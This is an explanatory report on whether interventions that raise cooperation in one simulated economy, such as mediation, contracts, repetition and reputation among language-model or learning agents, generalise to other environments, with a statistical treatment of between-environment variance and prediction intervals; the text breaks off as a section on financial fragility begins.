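# Do interventions that promote cooperation in one simulated economy work in others?

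## What does a simulated economy show when an intervention raises cooperation?

A simulated economy is a computer model in which several agents produce, trade, share or contribute resources under fixed rules. Researchers use such models to study what happens when a rule changes, for instance when traders can sign binding contracts or group members can fine one another. They run the model with and without the new rule and compare the outcomes. Economists have long used these agent-based models to study human behaviour, and language models now act as the agents in some of them, such as the online shopping market in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*. Most of the evidence comes from very few settings. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who compare several rule changes across four games in *CoopEval*, note that earlier studies tested a single rule change in one or two games.

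In this report, an environment is a simulated economy with a particular set of rules, payoffs, number of agents and information available to them. Changing any of these gives another environment. An intervention is a change to the rules or instructions that aims to raise cooperation. A run is one execution of the simulation from a given random seed, the number that fixes its chance events. The effect of an intervention is the difference it makes to an outcome, such as the rate of cooperation or the total payoff. Mechanism design is the study of how to choose rules so that self-interested agents produce a desired outcome.

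### Dilemmas, agents and interventions

In a social dilemma each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest example. These are the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues use, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives the general conditions for a social dilemma. R is the payoff when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. A game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S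 and 2R > T + S, and if players have at least one motive to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both motives.

Three kinds of agent appear in this research. Rule-based agents follow a strategy that the researcher writes in advance, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. In evolutionary versions, agents also imitate strategies that earn more. Agents trained by reinforcement learning find a strategy by trial and error, adjusting their behaviour to raise their long-run reward. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, stress that each of these agents faces an unstable situation because the others are learning too. Language-model agents read a description of the situation and reply with an action. Researchers have to build the two older kinds for a particular intervention,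 whereas one language model can read the rules of many games.

Several interventions are common. Repetition lets the same agents meet again, so each can respond to the other's past conduct. With reputation, an agent can see how a new partner has treated others. Mediation lets agents hand their decision to a third party. A contract attaches payments between agents to particular actions. Punishment lets an agent or institution pay to lower a defector's payoff, and reward lets them pay to raise a cooperator's. A tax takes part of each agent's income and redistributes it, as in the AI Economist, a simulation in which a learning planner sets the rates.

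### A market of eighteen language-model agents

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tests several of these interventions in one market. Eighteen agents, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V3, traded three goods for 200 rounds. Six agents produced each good, and no agent gained anything from consuming the good it produced. Making a unit lowered an agent's utility (its payoff) by 1 point, and consuming a unit it needed raised its utility by 3. An agent that made two units, swapped them for one unit of each of the other goods and consumed both gained 6 − 2 = 4 points in that round. An agent that made two units and found no partner lost 2.

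The dilemma arises when agents trade, because an agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. The market has no money, and each agent can trade only with seven to nine neighbours. A fifth of all stock spoils every round, so hoarding is a poor defence against being cheated. Ng and Shen instructed every agent to care only about its own total utility.

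In the baseline condition, the agents could send private and public messages. Seven further conditions each added one intervention. Ng and Shen also introduced agents that always defect. There were four of these from round 51, eight from round 101 and sixteen from round 151, when they made up 47% of the market. The table gives the average utility of the other, "honest" agents, summed over rounds.

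| Condition | Rule added | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | If both parties hand a trade to the mediator, neither can defect | 359 | 407 | 1556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents can drop trading partners and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1352 |
| Governance | A regulator warns, fines and suspends offenders | 318 | 319 | 1288 |
| Baseline | None | 318 | 283 | 1209 |
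| Contracting | Two agents can sign a contract with a penalty of 6 for breach | 271 | 287 | 1130 |
| Global reputation | All agents see a trust score for each agent | 283 | 256 | 1105 |
| Judicial | A victim can pay 1 to file a complaint; a guilty agent pays 5 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent can pay 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation did best, 29% above the baseline. Four of the seven interventions, including contracting, left honest agents worse off than talk alone. Tewolde and colleagues, however, had found contracting among the most effective interventions in simpler games. Ng and Shen attribute the ranking to friction. Handing a trade to the mediator took one step and cost nothing, and agents did it for 57.8% of trades. Contracts needed a proposal, a review and a signature. Agents let many of them lapse and broke 21.3% of those that came due.

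Mediation's advantage grew from 13% before any defectors joined to 44% in the last fifty of the 200 rounds. Part of that growth came from the baseline, which declined as defectors arrived. The rest came from utility under mediation, which rose from 359 to 407. Ng and Shen interpret this rise as recovery under pressure. But no condition ran for 200 rounds without defectors, so the rise could equally have come from agents learning over time whom to trade with.

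The 29% gain came from adding a mediator to a market that already worked fairly well. The baseline agents met the same neighbours repeatedly and saw a lifetime record of each partner's defections. Honest agents in the baseline earned a positive return in every phase, even when nearly half the market consisted of defectors. We can therefore infer little from this gain about how mediation would work in a market of strangers.

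### From one market to a general claim

In their classic text on education research methods, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley distinguish two questions about any experiment. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in that experiment. External validity concerns which other populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect extends to.

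A simulation should have high internal validity because the researcher controls everything in it. The marketplace study has less than its ranking suggests because Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, which they list as a limitation. A language model's replies vary from one call to the next, and the program drew a new trading network for each run, so some of every gap in the table is due to chance. The 347-point gap between mediation and the baseline may well persist in repeated runs, but I am less confident in the 25-point gap between contracting and global reputation.

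The instructions also differed. Those for the mediation condition included the line "Delegation is your strongest tool against defection", so the measured gain is the combined effect of the mediator and this advice.

Suppose that further runs confirm the gain. "Mediation raises cooperation" can still be a claim of four different scopes, where the scope of a claim is the set of agents, rules and settings for which the result should hold:

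1. Mediation helps in this market, as Ng and Shen built it.
2. It helps in this market at other parameter values, such as faster spoilage or fewer neighbours.
3. It helps in other social dilemmas.
4. It helps among deployed AI agents, or among people.

The study is direct evidence only about the market Ng and Shen simulated, which used one language model, one production structure and one trading network design throughout. They did vary the number of defectors, and the advantage of mediation roughly tripled as that number grew. That is a reason to expect the size of the advantage to depend on other parameters too.

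Other social dilemmas may lack the feature that made mediation useful. A mediator can guarantee both sides of a trade, but a fishery or a common fund has no such pair of deliveries. Knowing that two games have the same payoff structure also doesn't help much in predicting whether an intervention will work in both. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) presents two games that are both prisoner's dilemmas when reduced to a payoff table. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can temporarily knock each other out of play. In Wolfpack, two agents hunt and share the reward if both are near the prey. Agents with larger neural networks attacked each other more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack.

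The claim about deployed agents matters commercially because Google has launched protocols through which software agents communicate and pay one another. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), which presents another simulated market, cites these protocols as part of its motivation. Deployed agents would run on different models and serve different owners, whereas Ng and Shen gave every honest agent the same model and goal.

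Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, put the gap between an experiment and its target into an equation:

δ̂_S = δ_P + b_S1 + b_S2 + b_P + b_V

Here δ̂_S is the researcher's estimate of the effect in the sample, and δ_P is the effect in the population of interest. The terms b_S1 and b_S2 are failures of internal validity, which occur when the treated and untreated groups differed from the start or would respond differently to the treatment. The term b_P arises when the sample responds differently from the population of interest, and b_V when the researcher's treatment or outcome measure differs from the one that matters. Random assignment removes the internal biases on average, but not b_P or b_V. Findley and colleagues add that changes can interact, so a result may hold in a new year, or with a new outcome measure, but fail when both change.

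Replication differs from generalisation. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines a result as replicable if studies of the same question, each with its own data, give consistent answers, and as generalisable to the extent that it applies in other contexts or populations. A second team that rebuilt the market and again found that mediation ranked first would replicate the result. To show that the result generalises, the team would have to find the same advantage in another setting.

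### Cooperation and welfare are different outcomes

The bias b_V is easy to overlook in this field because researchers often measure cooperation when they care about welfare, the total payoff of the population after all costs. The two diverged in the marketplace. The baseline produced 12,563 trades and mediation only 8,330, so measuring cooperation by the number of trades would rank the baseline higher.

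Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, study the problem with rule-based agents in a prisoner's dilemma with R = 1, S = −1, T = 2 and P = 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the pair earns −1 + 2 = 1. If the cooperator then gives up 1 to reduce the defector's payoff by 3, the pair's total drops to −3, below the 0 that two defectors would earn. The threat of punishment may well turn defectors into cooperators, but each punishment carried out lowers the total payoff. In most of the cases they examined, punishment by other agents produced more cooperation than reward but less welfare. The welfare result for reward depends on the assumption that each reward creates new payoff, as when the giver loses 1 and the recipient gains 3.

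Fines from an outside institution show the same split between cooperation and welfare. When the institution can take three units from a defector for each unit it spends, welfare peaks at a fine of about 1.6, where roughly 80% of agents cooperate. Heavier fines raise cooperation further but reduce welfare. Even so, *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) reports that models of outside interventions largely leave out welfare.

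Experiments on people give the clearest case of an effect that carries over for one outcome and perhaps not for the other. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) reports an experiment in which 120 students played a public goods game in groups of four for 30 periods. Each player received 20 units per period and chose how many to put into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each unit contributed returned 0.4 to its contributor and 1.6 to the group as a whole. Some groups could not punish. In others, each member had one anonymous chance per period to pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member. In a third set of groups, members could punish repeatedly and retaliate.

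Average contributions were 5.2 units without punishment, 13.5 with a single chance to punish and 12.6 when players could retaliate, so punishment raised cooperation in both settings. In the second half of the experiment, players earned 22.7 without punishment and 27.7 with the single chance, a statistically significant gain. With retaliation they earned only 24.3, because some players fell into feuds and kept paying to punish one another. Engelmann and Nikiforakis could not statistically distinguish that amount from the earnings without punishment.

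With only ten groups per condition, the difference in earnings between the two forms of punishment was not significant either (p = 0.33), so the experiment does not prove that retaliation wiped out the benefit. The length of play matters too. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024) saw contributions climb throughout 40 rounds of costly punishment, but they note that groups need many interactions to recover what punishment costs them. An experiment that ended after ten rounds could therefore show the same success in raising cooperation as a longer one, but the opposite effect on welfare.

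## Why can more runs of one simulation not show that a result is general?

Repeating a ten-round punishment experiment a thousand times would not show what happens in round forty, because every repetition stops at round ten. Similarly, more runs of one simulated economy reduce the error from chance within that economy, but not the error from having picked that economy instead of another. A simple statistical model separates these two errors.

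### Two sources of error

Suppose researchers test an intervention in J environments. In each one they make K runs with the intervention and K matching runs without it, so that each pair of runs gives one measured effect. For pair k in environment j:

measured effect = μ + u_j + e_jk

Here μ is the average effect over all the environments the claim is meant to cover. The term u_j is the difference between the true effect in environment j and that average, and its variance, τ², is the between-environment variance. The term e_jk is the chance error of one pair of runs, with variance σ². *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) uses the same model to combine medical studies, with studies in place of environments.

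Researchers estimate μ by averaging all JK measurements. That average equals μ, plus the mean of J values of u_j, plus the mean of JK values of e_jk. The mean of J independent quantities that each have variance τ² has variance τ²/J, and the same rule applies to the chance errors. So:

variance of the estimated mean effect = τ²/J + σ²/(JK)

With one environment, the variance is τ² + σ²/K. More runs increase K, which shrinks only the second term, so the variance approaches τ² but never falls below it.

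One environment doesn't provide an estimate of τ² either. Every run in it shares the same u_1, so the scatter among runs reflects only σ². A measured effect of 20 points could come from an average effect of 20 in a typical environment, or from an average effect of 5 in an environment that adds 15, and the data would look the same in both cases. With two or more environments, researchers can start to tell these cases apart. They can estimate τ² by computing the mean effect in each environment, taking the variance of those means, and subtracting σ²/K, the part expected from chance alone.

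### A worked example

In an invented example, an intervention raises the cooperation rate by 20 percentage points on average (μ = 20). The true effect varies between environments with a standard deviation of 15 points (τ = 15), and chance variation between runs has a standard deviation of 10 points (σ = 10). The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. The table compares the standard error researchers would calculate from the scatter among runs with the true standard error for μ.

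| Environments | Runs in each | Standard error from runs alone | True standard error for μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.2 | 15.3 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 25 | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

A team that makes 100 runs in one environment will report a 95% confidence interval of about 2 points on either side of its estimate. This interval is correct for the effect in that environment, but if the team presents it as an interval for μ, it will contain μ only about 10% of the time.

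An intervention that increases cooperation on average can still reduce it in some environments. Zero lies 20/15 = 1.33 standard deviations below the mean, so if the true effects follow a normal distribution, the intervention reduces cooperation in about 9% of environments. Under other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, the share could be anywhere from zero to about 36%.

For a fixed number of runs, the true standard error is smallest when every run is in a different environment. But with only one run in each, researchers couldn't tell an environment where the intervention does harm from an unlucky run, and building a new environment usually costs far more than running one. If building an environment costs as much as c runs, making K = (σ/τ)√c runs in each gives the most precise estimate of μ for a given budget. In the example, with c = 100, that is about seven runs per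 environment. A team with money for several hundred runs would do better to build a few more environments.

These conclusions depend on the size of τ. If τ were 2 points instead of 15, 100 runs in one environment would estimate μ to within about 2 points, and the intervention would almost never do harm. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* explains that a fixed-effect analysis assumes all studies estimate the same effect, which means τ is zero. Higgins and colleagues think researchers in medicine and the social sciences can seldom justify that assumption, because their studies differ in many ways. The team with one environment is making the same assumption and has no data that could contradict it.

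### Predicting the effect in a new environment

The average effect of an intervention is only part of what someone needs to know before using it in a new setting. Higgins and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of studies. The first consists of eight real trials of albumin, a blood protein, in critically ill patients, which gave consistent results. The second is an artificial set of 80 studies whose effects vary widely in size and direction. They constructed it so that its average effect and standard error exactly match those of the first. A reader who saw only those two numbers would think the two treatments were equally dependable.

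Their remedy is a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true effect in a new study of a similar kind. Applied to environments, the formula is:

estimated μ ± t × √(estimated τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the estimated μ. The multiplier t comes from the t-distribution with J − 2 degrees of freedom. It is large when J is small because a few environments give only a rough estimate of τ². Higgins and colleagues describe J − 2 as a compromise that lets researchers use the method with as few as three studies.

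They apply the formula to 14 studies comparing how well people with eating disorders and healthy controls switch between tasks. The 95% interval for the average deficit ran from 0.19 to 0.53 standard deviations, well above zero. The prediction interval for a new study ran from −0.01 to 0.74. The average deficit was therefore well established, but the true deficit in a new study could still be about zero. Their Bayesian analysis, which accounts more fully for the uncertainty about τ², gave a wider prediction interval, from −0.12 to 0.84.

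The next table gives prediction intervals for the invented intervention, with ten runs in each environment. It assumes that the researchers' estimates of μ, τ and σ happen to be exactly right.

| Environments | Multiplier t | 95% prediction interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.71 | −201 to 241 |
| 4 | 4.30 | −52 to 92 |
| 5 | 3.18 | −32 to 72 |
| 10 | 2.31 | −16 to 56 |
| 30 | 2.05 | −11 to 51 |
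| Unlimited | 1.96 | −9 to 49 |

The interval from three environments covers every possible change in the cooperation rate, from a fall of 100 percentage points to a rise of 100. Running the simulation a million times in each environment would move each end of the interval by only about one point. With two environments, the formula has no degrees of freedom and gives no interval.

The interval also stays wide at the bottom of the table, for a different reason. The true effect ranges from about −9 to 49 points across 95% of environments, and testing more of them measures that range more accurately but does not narrow it. To predict the effect more closely, researchers would have to find out which features of an environment make the effect larger or smaller.

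With few environments, a 95% prediction interval may contain the effect in a new environment less than 95% of the time. Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, explain that the formula uses an estimate of τ² as if it were the true value, which is only safe with many studies. In their simulations, the resulting intervals contained the new effect less often than they should have. Their alternative, which uses a bootstrap to simulate the uncertainty about τ², came close to 95%, but it can't replace the information that a fourth or fifth environment would have added.

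### What an unbroken record of successes shows

Researchers often report something simpler than an interval, namely that the intervention worked in every environment they tried. Suppose it fails in a share p of all environments. If a team tests n environments independently of one another, the probability that it sees no failure is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that leaves this probability at 5% or more is:

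1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the share of failing environments after n successes in n trials.

| Successes in a row | Share of environments that may still fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | up to 95% |
| 4 | up to 53% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 30 | up to 10% |
| 59 | up to 5% |

An intervention that succeeded in all four games of *CoopEval* could still, judging from that count alone, fail in half of all comparable games. This is a worst case, and the true share of failures may well be much lower. But a team can easily see only successes even when failures are fairly common. In the worked example, where the intervention fails in 9% of environments, a team that tests four environments has a 68% chance of seeing only successes, and a team that tests ten has a 38% chance.

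Unlike the 9% figure, the bound doesn't require a normal distribution. However, it ignores the size of the effects, even though ten gains of 40 points are more reassuring than ten gains of 2. It also assumes that the researchers have correctly classified every environment as a success or a failure. They need enough runs in each environment to do that, especially where the effect is close to zero.

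### The same mistake in psychology

Psychologists worked through this problem decades ago in experiments that sampled words rather than environments. Suppose fifty people read twenty nouns and twenty verbs, and recognise the nouns faster. Some of the nouns may be easy for reasons unrelated to grammar, such as being short or common. Another thousand readers would see the same easy nouns, so they would produce the same difference with a much smaller standard error.

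Clark (1973) named the mistake in the title of his paper, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Researchers who commit it analyse their data as if the forty words were the only words of interest, and then draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. According to *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a post on the blog Psychological Statistics, Coleman had raised the problem in 1964, but it was Clark who made it prominent and proposed a test to deal with it. The test combines two standard statistics. F₁ compares the noun–verb difference with its variation across people, and F₂ compares it with its variation across words:

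min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

More readers can raise F₁ without limit, but min F′ stays below F₂. Many readers therefore can't make up for too few words, just as increasing K doesn't reduce the term τ²/J.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulated data to measure how often the mistake produces false results. In extreme cases, researchers who relied on F₁ alone or F₂ alone would find an effect that did not exist at least ten times as often as they intended. For a test with an intended error rate of 5%, that means at least half the time. They also found that when words differ little from one another, min F′ is too cautious and misses real effects.

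Other psychologists extended the argument beyond language. Wells and Windschitl (1999) recommended that experimenters use several instances of any category whose members might differ, a practice known as stimulus sampling. Judd, Westfall and Kenny, in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), applied the argument to studies of implicit attitudes, in which participants respond to photographs of particular Black and white people. Few of these studies accounted for the fact that the experimenter could have picked other photographs.

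In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni extends the argument to everything researchers want to generalise over, including tasks and research sites. He complains that psychologists' stated conclusions often have little to do with the quantities they estimated. In Ng and Shen's case, enough runs could establish that "mediation raised utility in this market", which is a claim about μ + u_1. The broader claim that "mediation raises utility" is about μ, or about most values of μ + u_j, and its uncertainty includes τ².

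### What seeds and confidence intervals do establish

Repeated runs are still necessary, because a researcher who has made one run per condition, as Ng and Shen did, doesn't yet know the effect even in their own environment. Repeated runs from different seeds, with a confidence interval, show whether the effect there is larger than chance would produce.

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2022. A third gave no proper measure of uncertainty, and many used a single environment. The review covers agents that share one reward, so it leaves out social dilemmas, but its statistical points don't depend on the payoffs.

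Gorsane and colleagues propose a protocol that by default requires ten independent training runs for each algorithm and task, with 95% confidence intervals. It separates training runs from evaluation episodes, which researchers run at regular intervals during training to see how well the agents play so far. A team can play hundreds of episodes with the agents from one training run with little computation, but those episodes only show how that group of agents behaves. A second group, trained from another seed, may have learned something different. Similarly, more runs of one simulation do not show whether a result holds in another.

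Gorsane and colleagues also show that changing the environments can change which algorithm looks better, even when the number of runs stays the same. They reanalysed published data on QMIX and VDN, two algorithms that train teams of agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft. The data held five runs of each algorithm on each of 14 maps. Across all 14 maps, QMIX performed better and learned from less experience. Gorsane and colleagues then kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a typical selection in the papers they reviewed. On those six, the algorithms performed equally well, and VDN learned from less experience. Careful analysis of the runs therefore doesn't protect against such a reversal. Gorsane and colleagues selected the six maps to make this point, so the example doesn't show how often reversals happen.

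For results that span several tasks, the protocol recommends a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing runs within each task and recalculates the overall score. The list of tasks never changes, so the resulting interval reflects chance variation between runs but not the choice of tasks. In Clark's terms, the method treats the tasks as fixed. This is appropriate for comparing algorithms on an agreed benchmark, but the interval would be too narrow for a claim about new tasks. Gorsane and colleagues also advise researchers to use more than one environment and to prefer environments designed to test generalisation.

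Confidence intervals from one laboratory's runs also leave out variation between laboratories. When Gorsane and colleagues compared published results for QMIX on the same StarCraft map, they found large differences between papers. The game version and length of training explained some of these differences, but papers that matched on both still differed, probably because of unreported programming details.

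### Are environments a sample of anything?

In the model, each u_j is a draw from a distribution, but researchers design environments, often by modifying earlier ones. They don't draw them at random, and there is no list of all social dilemmas to sample from. A critic could therefore say that "the average over environments" and "9% of environments" have no definite meaning.

Medical trials raise the same difficulty, since researchers plan each one in light of earlier results. Higgins and colleagues reply that the model requires a judgement of exchangeability, not random sampling of studies. Exchangeability means that before seeing the results, nobody has grounds to expect a larger effect in one study than in another. Formally, shuffling the labels of the studies leaves the joint probability distribution of the effects unchanged. Under broad conditions, anyone who accepts this judgement can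 treat the effects as independent draws from a common distribution.

The judgement that environments are exchangeable can be wrong, and for simulated economies it often will be. For instance, there is reason to expect mediation to have a larger effect in a market than in a fishery. Higgins and colleagues allow for such cases by including the known feature in the model and applying exchangeability only to the differences that remain. The environment in which a team developed its intervention is a harder case. The team probably adjusted the intervention until it worked there, so u_1 is likely to be positive, and the environment is not exchangeable with ones the team has never seen.

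Environments from one laboratory may also resemble each other too closely. Suppose that half of τ² in the worked example comes from design choices that all ten environments share, such as the same trading rules and the same type of agent. Averaging over the ten does not reduce that half. The variance becomes 112.5 + 112.5/10 + 1 = 124.75, which gives a standard error of 11.2 instead of 4.8. Ten related environments would then give a less precise estimate of μ than four independent ones.

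Rejecting the distribution of effects altogether would not support the general claim either. Higgins and colleagues write that researchers can treat effects as similar but not identical, explain their differences by measured features, or regard them as unrelated. If the effects are unrelated, a success in one environment is no evidence about any other.

Researchers literally sample environments in one situation, when a program generates them. Gorsane and colleagues describe benchmarks of this kind, in which researchers can develop a method on one random set of environments and test it on another. The average result over environments and the share of environments in which the method fails then have exact meanings, but both refer only to the environments the program can generate, which its designers chose.

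## What happens when one intervention is tried in several environments?

Few researchers have tested one intervention in several environments. Those who have usually find that it helps in most of them, but by very different amounts, and that the best intervention in one environment is often not the best in another.

### Guilt and envy in two games

An early comparison changed the agents' rewards instead of the rules. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained reinforcement-learning agents to maximise their own reward minus two penalties for inequality:

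U_i = r_i − α/(N−1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Here r_i is the agent's own reward, N is the number of agents, and the sums run over the other agents. The α term penalises an agent for earning less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy. The β term penalises it for earning more, which they compare to guilt. Because rewards arrive at different moments, the penalties depend on running totals in which older rewards count for less.

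Groups of five agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and a patch that agents strip bare never recovers. In both games an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50.

Agents without the penalties did badly in both games. Guilt helped a great deal in Cleanup, where two of the five agents took on most of the cleaning, but only slightly in Harvest. One envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing in Harvest, but envy did not help in Cleanup.

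Hughes and colleagues explain the difference by what cooperation requires in each game. In Cleanup, a guilty agent that is ahead can close the gap by cleaning, because cleaning creates apples for the others. Envy leads agents to fine whoever is ahead, and a fine for eating apples doesn't teach an agent to clean. In Harvest, cooperation means eating less, so fining an agent when it overeats discourages the behaviour that needs to change. Guilt is a poor guide there because the layout of apples keeps changing, and with it which agent is ahead.

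Envy also raised cooperation in Harvest, but the agents lost much of what they gathered to fines. Hughes and colleagues call the success of inequity aversion "task-conditional". One NeurIPS reviewer of *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) doubted that the method would help "beyond selected games in selected settings", but adjusted the score after agreeing that it could apply to many problems. The team would have concluded that guilt works and envy doesn't if it had tested only Cleanup, and almost the opposite if it had tested only Harvest.

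### What theory promises and what agents achieve

*CoopEval* is the broadest test of this kind with language models. Tewolde and colleagues begin with a theorem about Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If some other combination of actions would make every player better off than in a Nash equilibrium, players can obtain those better payoffs in equilibrium under repetition, reputation, mediation or contracts. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round.

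The prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects, shows how each mechanism works:

- **Repetition.** Both players cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever. If another round follows with probability δ, permanent cooperation is worth 2/(1 − δ). Defecting now is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays when δ is at least 0.5. At *CoopEval*'s value of 0.8, it is worth 10 points and defection 7.
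- **Mediation.** The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. A player who refuses therefore gets at most 1 point instead of 2.
- **Contracts.** Each player who cooperates collects 2 points from the other. Cooperating then earns 2 points whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1.
- **Reputation.** Future partners punish a defector. To do so fairly, they need to tell a player who exploited a cooperator from one who punished a defector, so they need to know about their partners' earlier partners too.

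*CoopEval* includes two versions of reputation. The fuller version traces the records of a partner's past partners. The simpler one shows only the partner's own recent rounds, and the theorem holds for it in a weaker form that lets players threaten punishments they would not want to carry out. In the experiments, agents saw only the last three rounds, so the weaker form applies to repetition and to both versions of reputation.

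Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models in four social dilemmas, instructing each model to maximise its own points. They tried every combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions. They scored payoffs from 0%, when everyone defects, to 100%, when everyone cooperates. The models scored 7% without any mechanism, 80% with contracts, 70% with mediation and 59% with repetition. They scored 32% with the simpler reputation system and 23% with the fuller one.

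The theorem is consistent with this gap because it shows only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, and the theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

The mechanisms also differ in how much each agent has to work out for itself. Under contracts and mediation, every agent proposed a contract or mediator and the group voted, so one good proposal was often enough for everybody. An agent that has accepted a good contract can see from the payoffs that cooperation is best. Under reputation, every agent has to interpret its partner's history. Uncertainty about other players appeared in 58% of the models' written reasoning under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism. The models even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record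 yet.

Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that "strategic legibility" may explain the gap, meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to decide well. Tewolde adds that the experiment compares particular versions of each mechanism. For example, the reputation systems gave agents no way to agree on what counts as bad conduct, and a version that did might rank higher.

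Much of the gap disappears in a population that changes over time. Tewolde and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a calculation in which models that earn more than average become more common. They started with equal shares of the six models and ran the calculation for 1,000 steps, using the payoffs from the experiment. Payoffs rose to between 99% and 100% under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to 2% without a mechanism. They could not apply the calculation to reputation, because results there depend on a whole sequence of partners. For the other three mechanisms, the shortfall in the original population came largely from models that selection would remove. The effect of a mechanism therefore also depends on which agents are present.

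### The same mechanisms in different games

The averages combine four quite different games. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to contribute to a fund, which grows by half and is split equally among all three. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gains 2 points and the other loses 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. The table shows each game's payoffs on the same percentage scale.

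| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% |
| Reputation, simpler | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% |
| Reputation, fuller | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% |

Contracts added between 65 and 84 points in every game. Repetition added nearly 80 points in the trust game but only about 30 in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, where three of the six models often defected in the first round even under repetition. Reputation did not help in the traveler's dilemma. Both versions scored slightly lower than having no mechanism, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

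From these results, we can roughly estimate τ, the standard deviation of the true effect between environments, at 7 points for contracts and 25 for repetition. With only four games, the 95% prediction interval for the effect in a new game starts at a gain of 36 points for contracts and a loss of 71 points for repetition, so even a large loss from repetition can't be ruled out. Both intervals assume that the new game is of the same kind as these four.

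Repetition and reputation differ mainly in whether an agent keeps the same partner. Changing partners every round lowered the score, even when agents could see each partner's record. The drop ranged from 16 points in the public goods game to 36 in the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues point out that a few defectors can spoil cooperation for everyone when partners keep changing. They contrast this result with an experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, in which people gave more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity. That experiment used a different game, in which people who had received help could pass it on to someone else, so the contrasting results may not reflect a difference between people and language models.

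In the trust game, contracts came third, behind repetition and mediation. Most models had difficulty designing a good contract. Between half and two-thirds of their proposals made cooperation stable, compared with 83% for the best model. The two players have different roles, so a contract that treats them alike may not work.

The order changed further in the stag hunt, a fifth game that Tewolde and colleagues included as a check. Each player does best by cooperating if the other does too, so the only reason to defect is fear that the other will. The average score without a mechanism was 3.67 points, and the highest possible was 5. The simpler reputation system came first with 4.96, followed by the fuller one with 4.89, repetition with 4.79 and mediation with 4.71. Contracts came last with 4.33. Two of the weaker models scored only 3.53 under contracts, and the researchers suspect the procedure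 was too complicated for these models.

### Three ways to stop a financial collapse

The games in *CoopEval* have fixed payoffs. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, test interventions in settings where each decision changes what the next agent faces. Their framework, FRAIL, has three settings:

- **Bank run.** Fifteen depositors decide each round whether to withdraw their money. The bank has little cash and must sell assets at a loss to meet heavy withdrawals.
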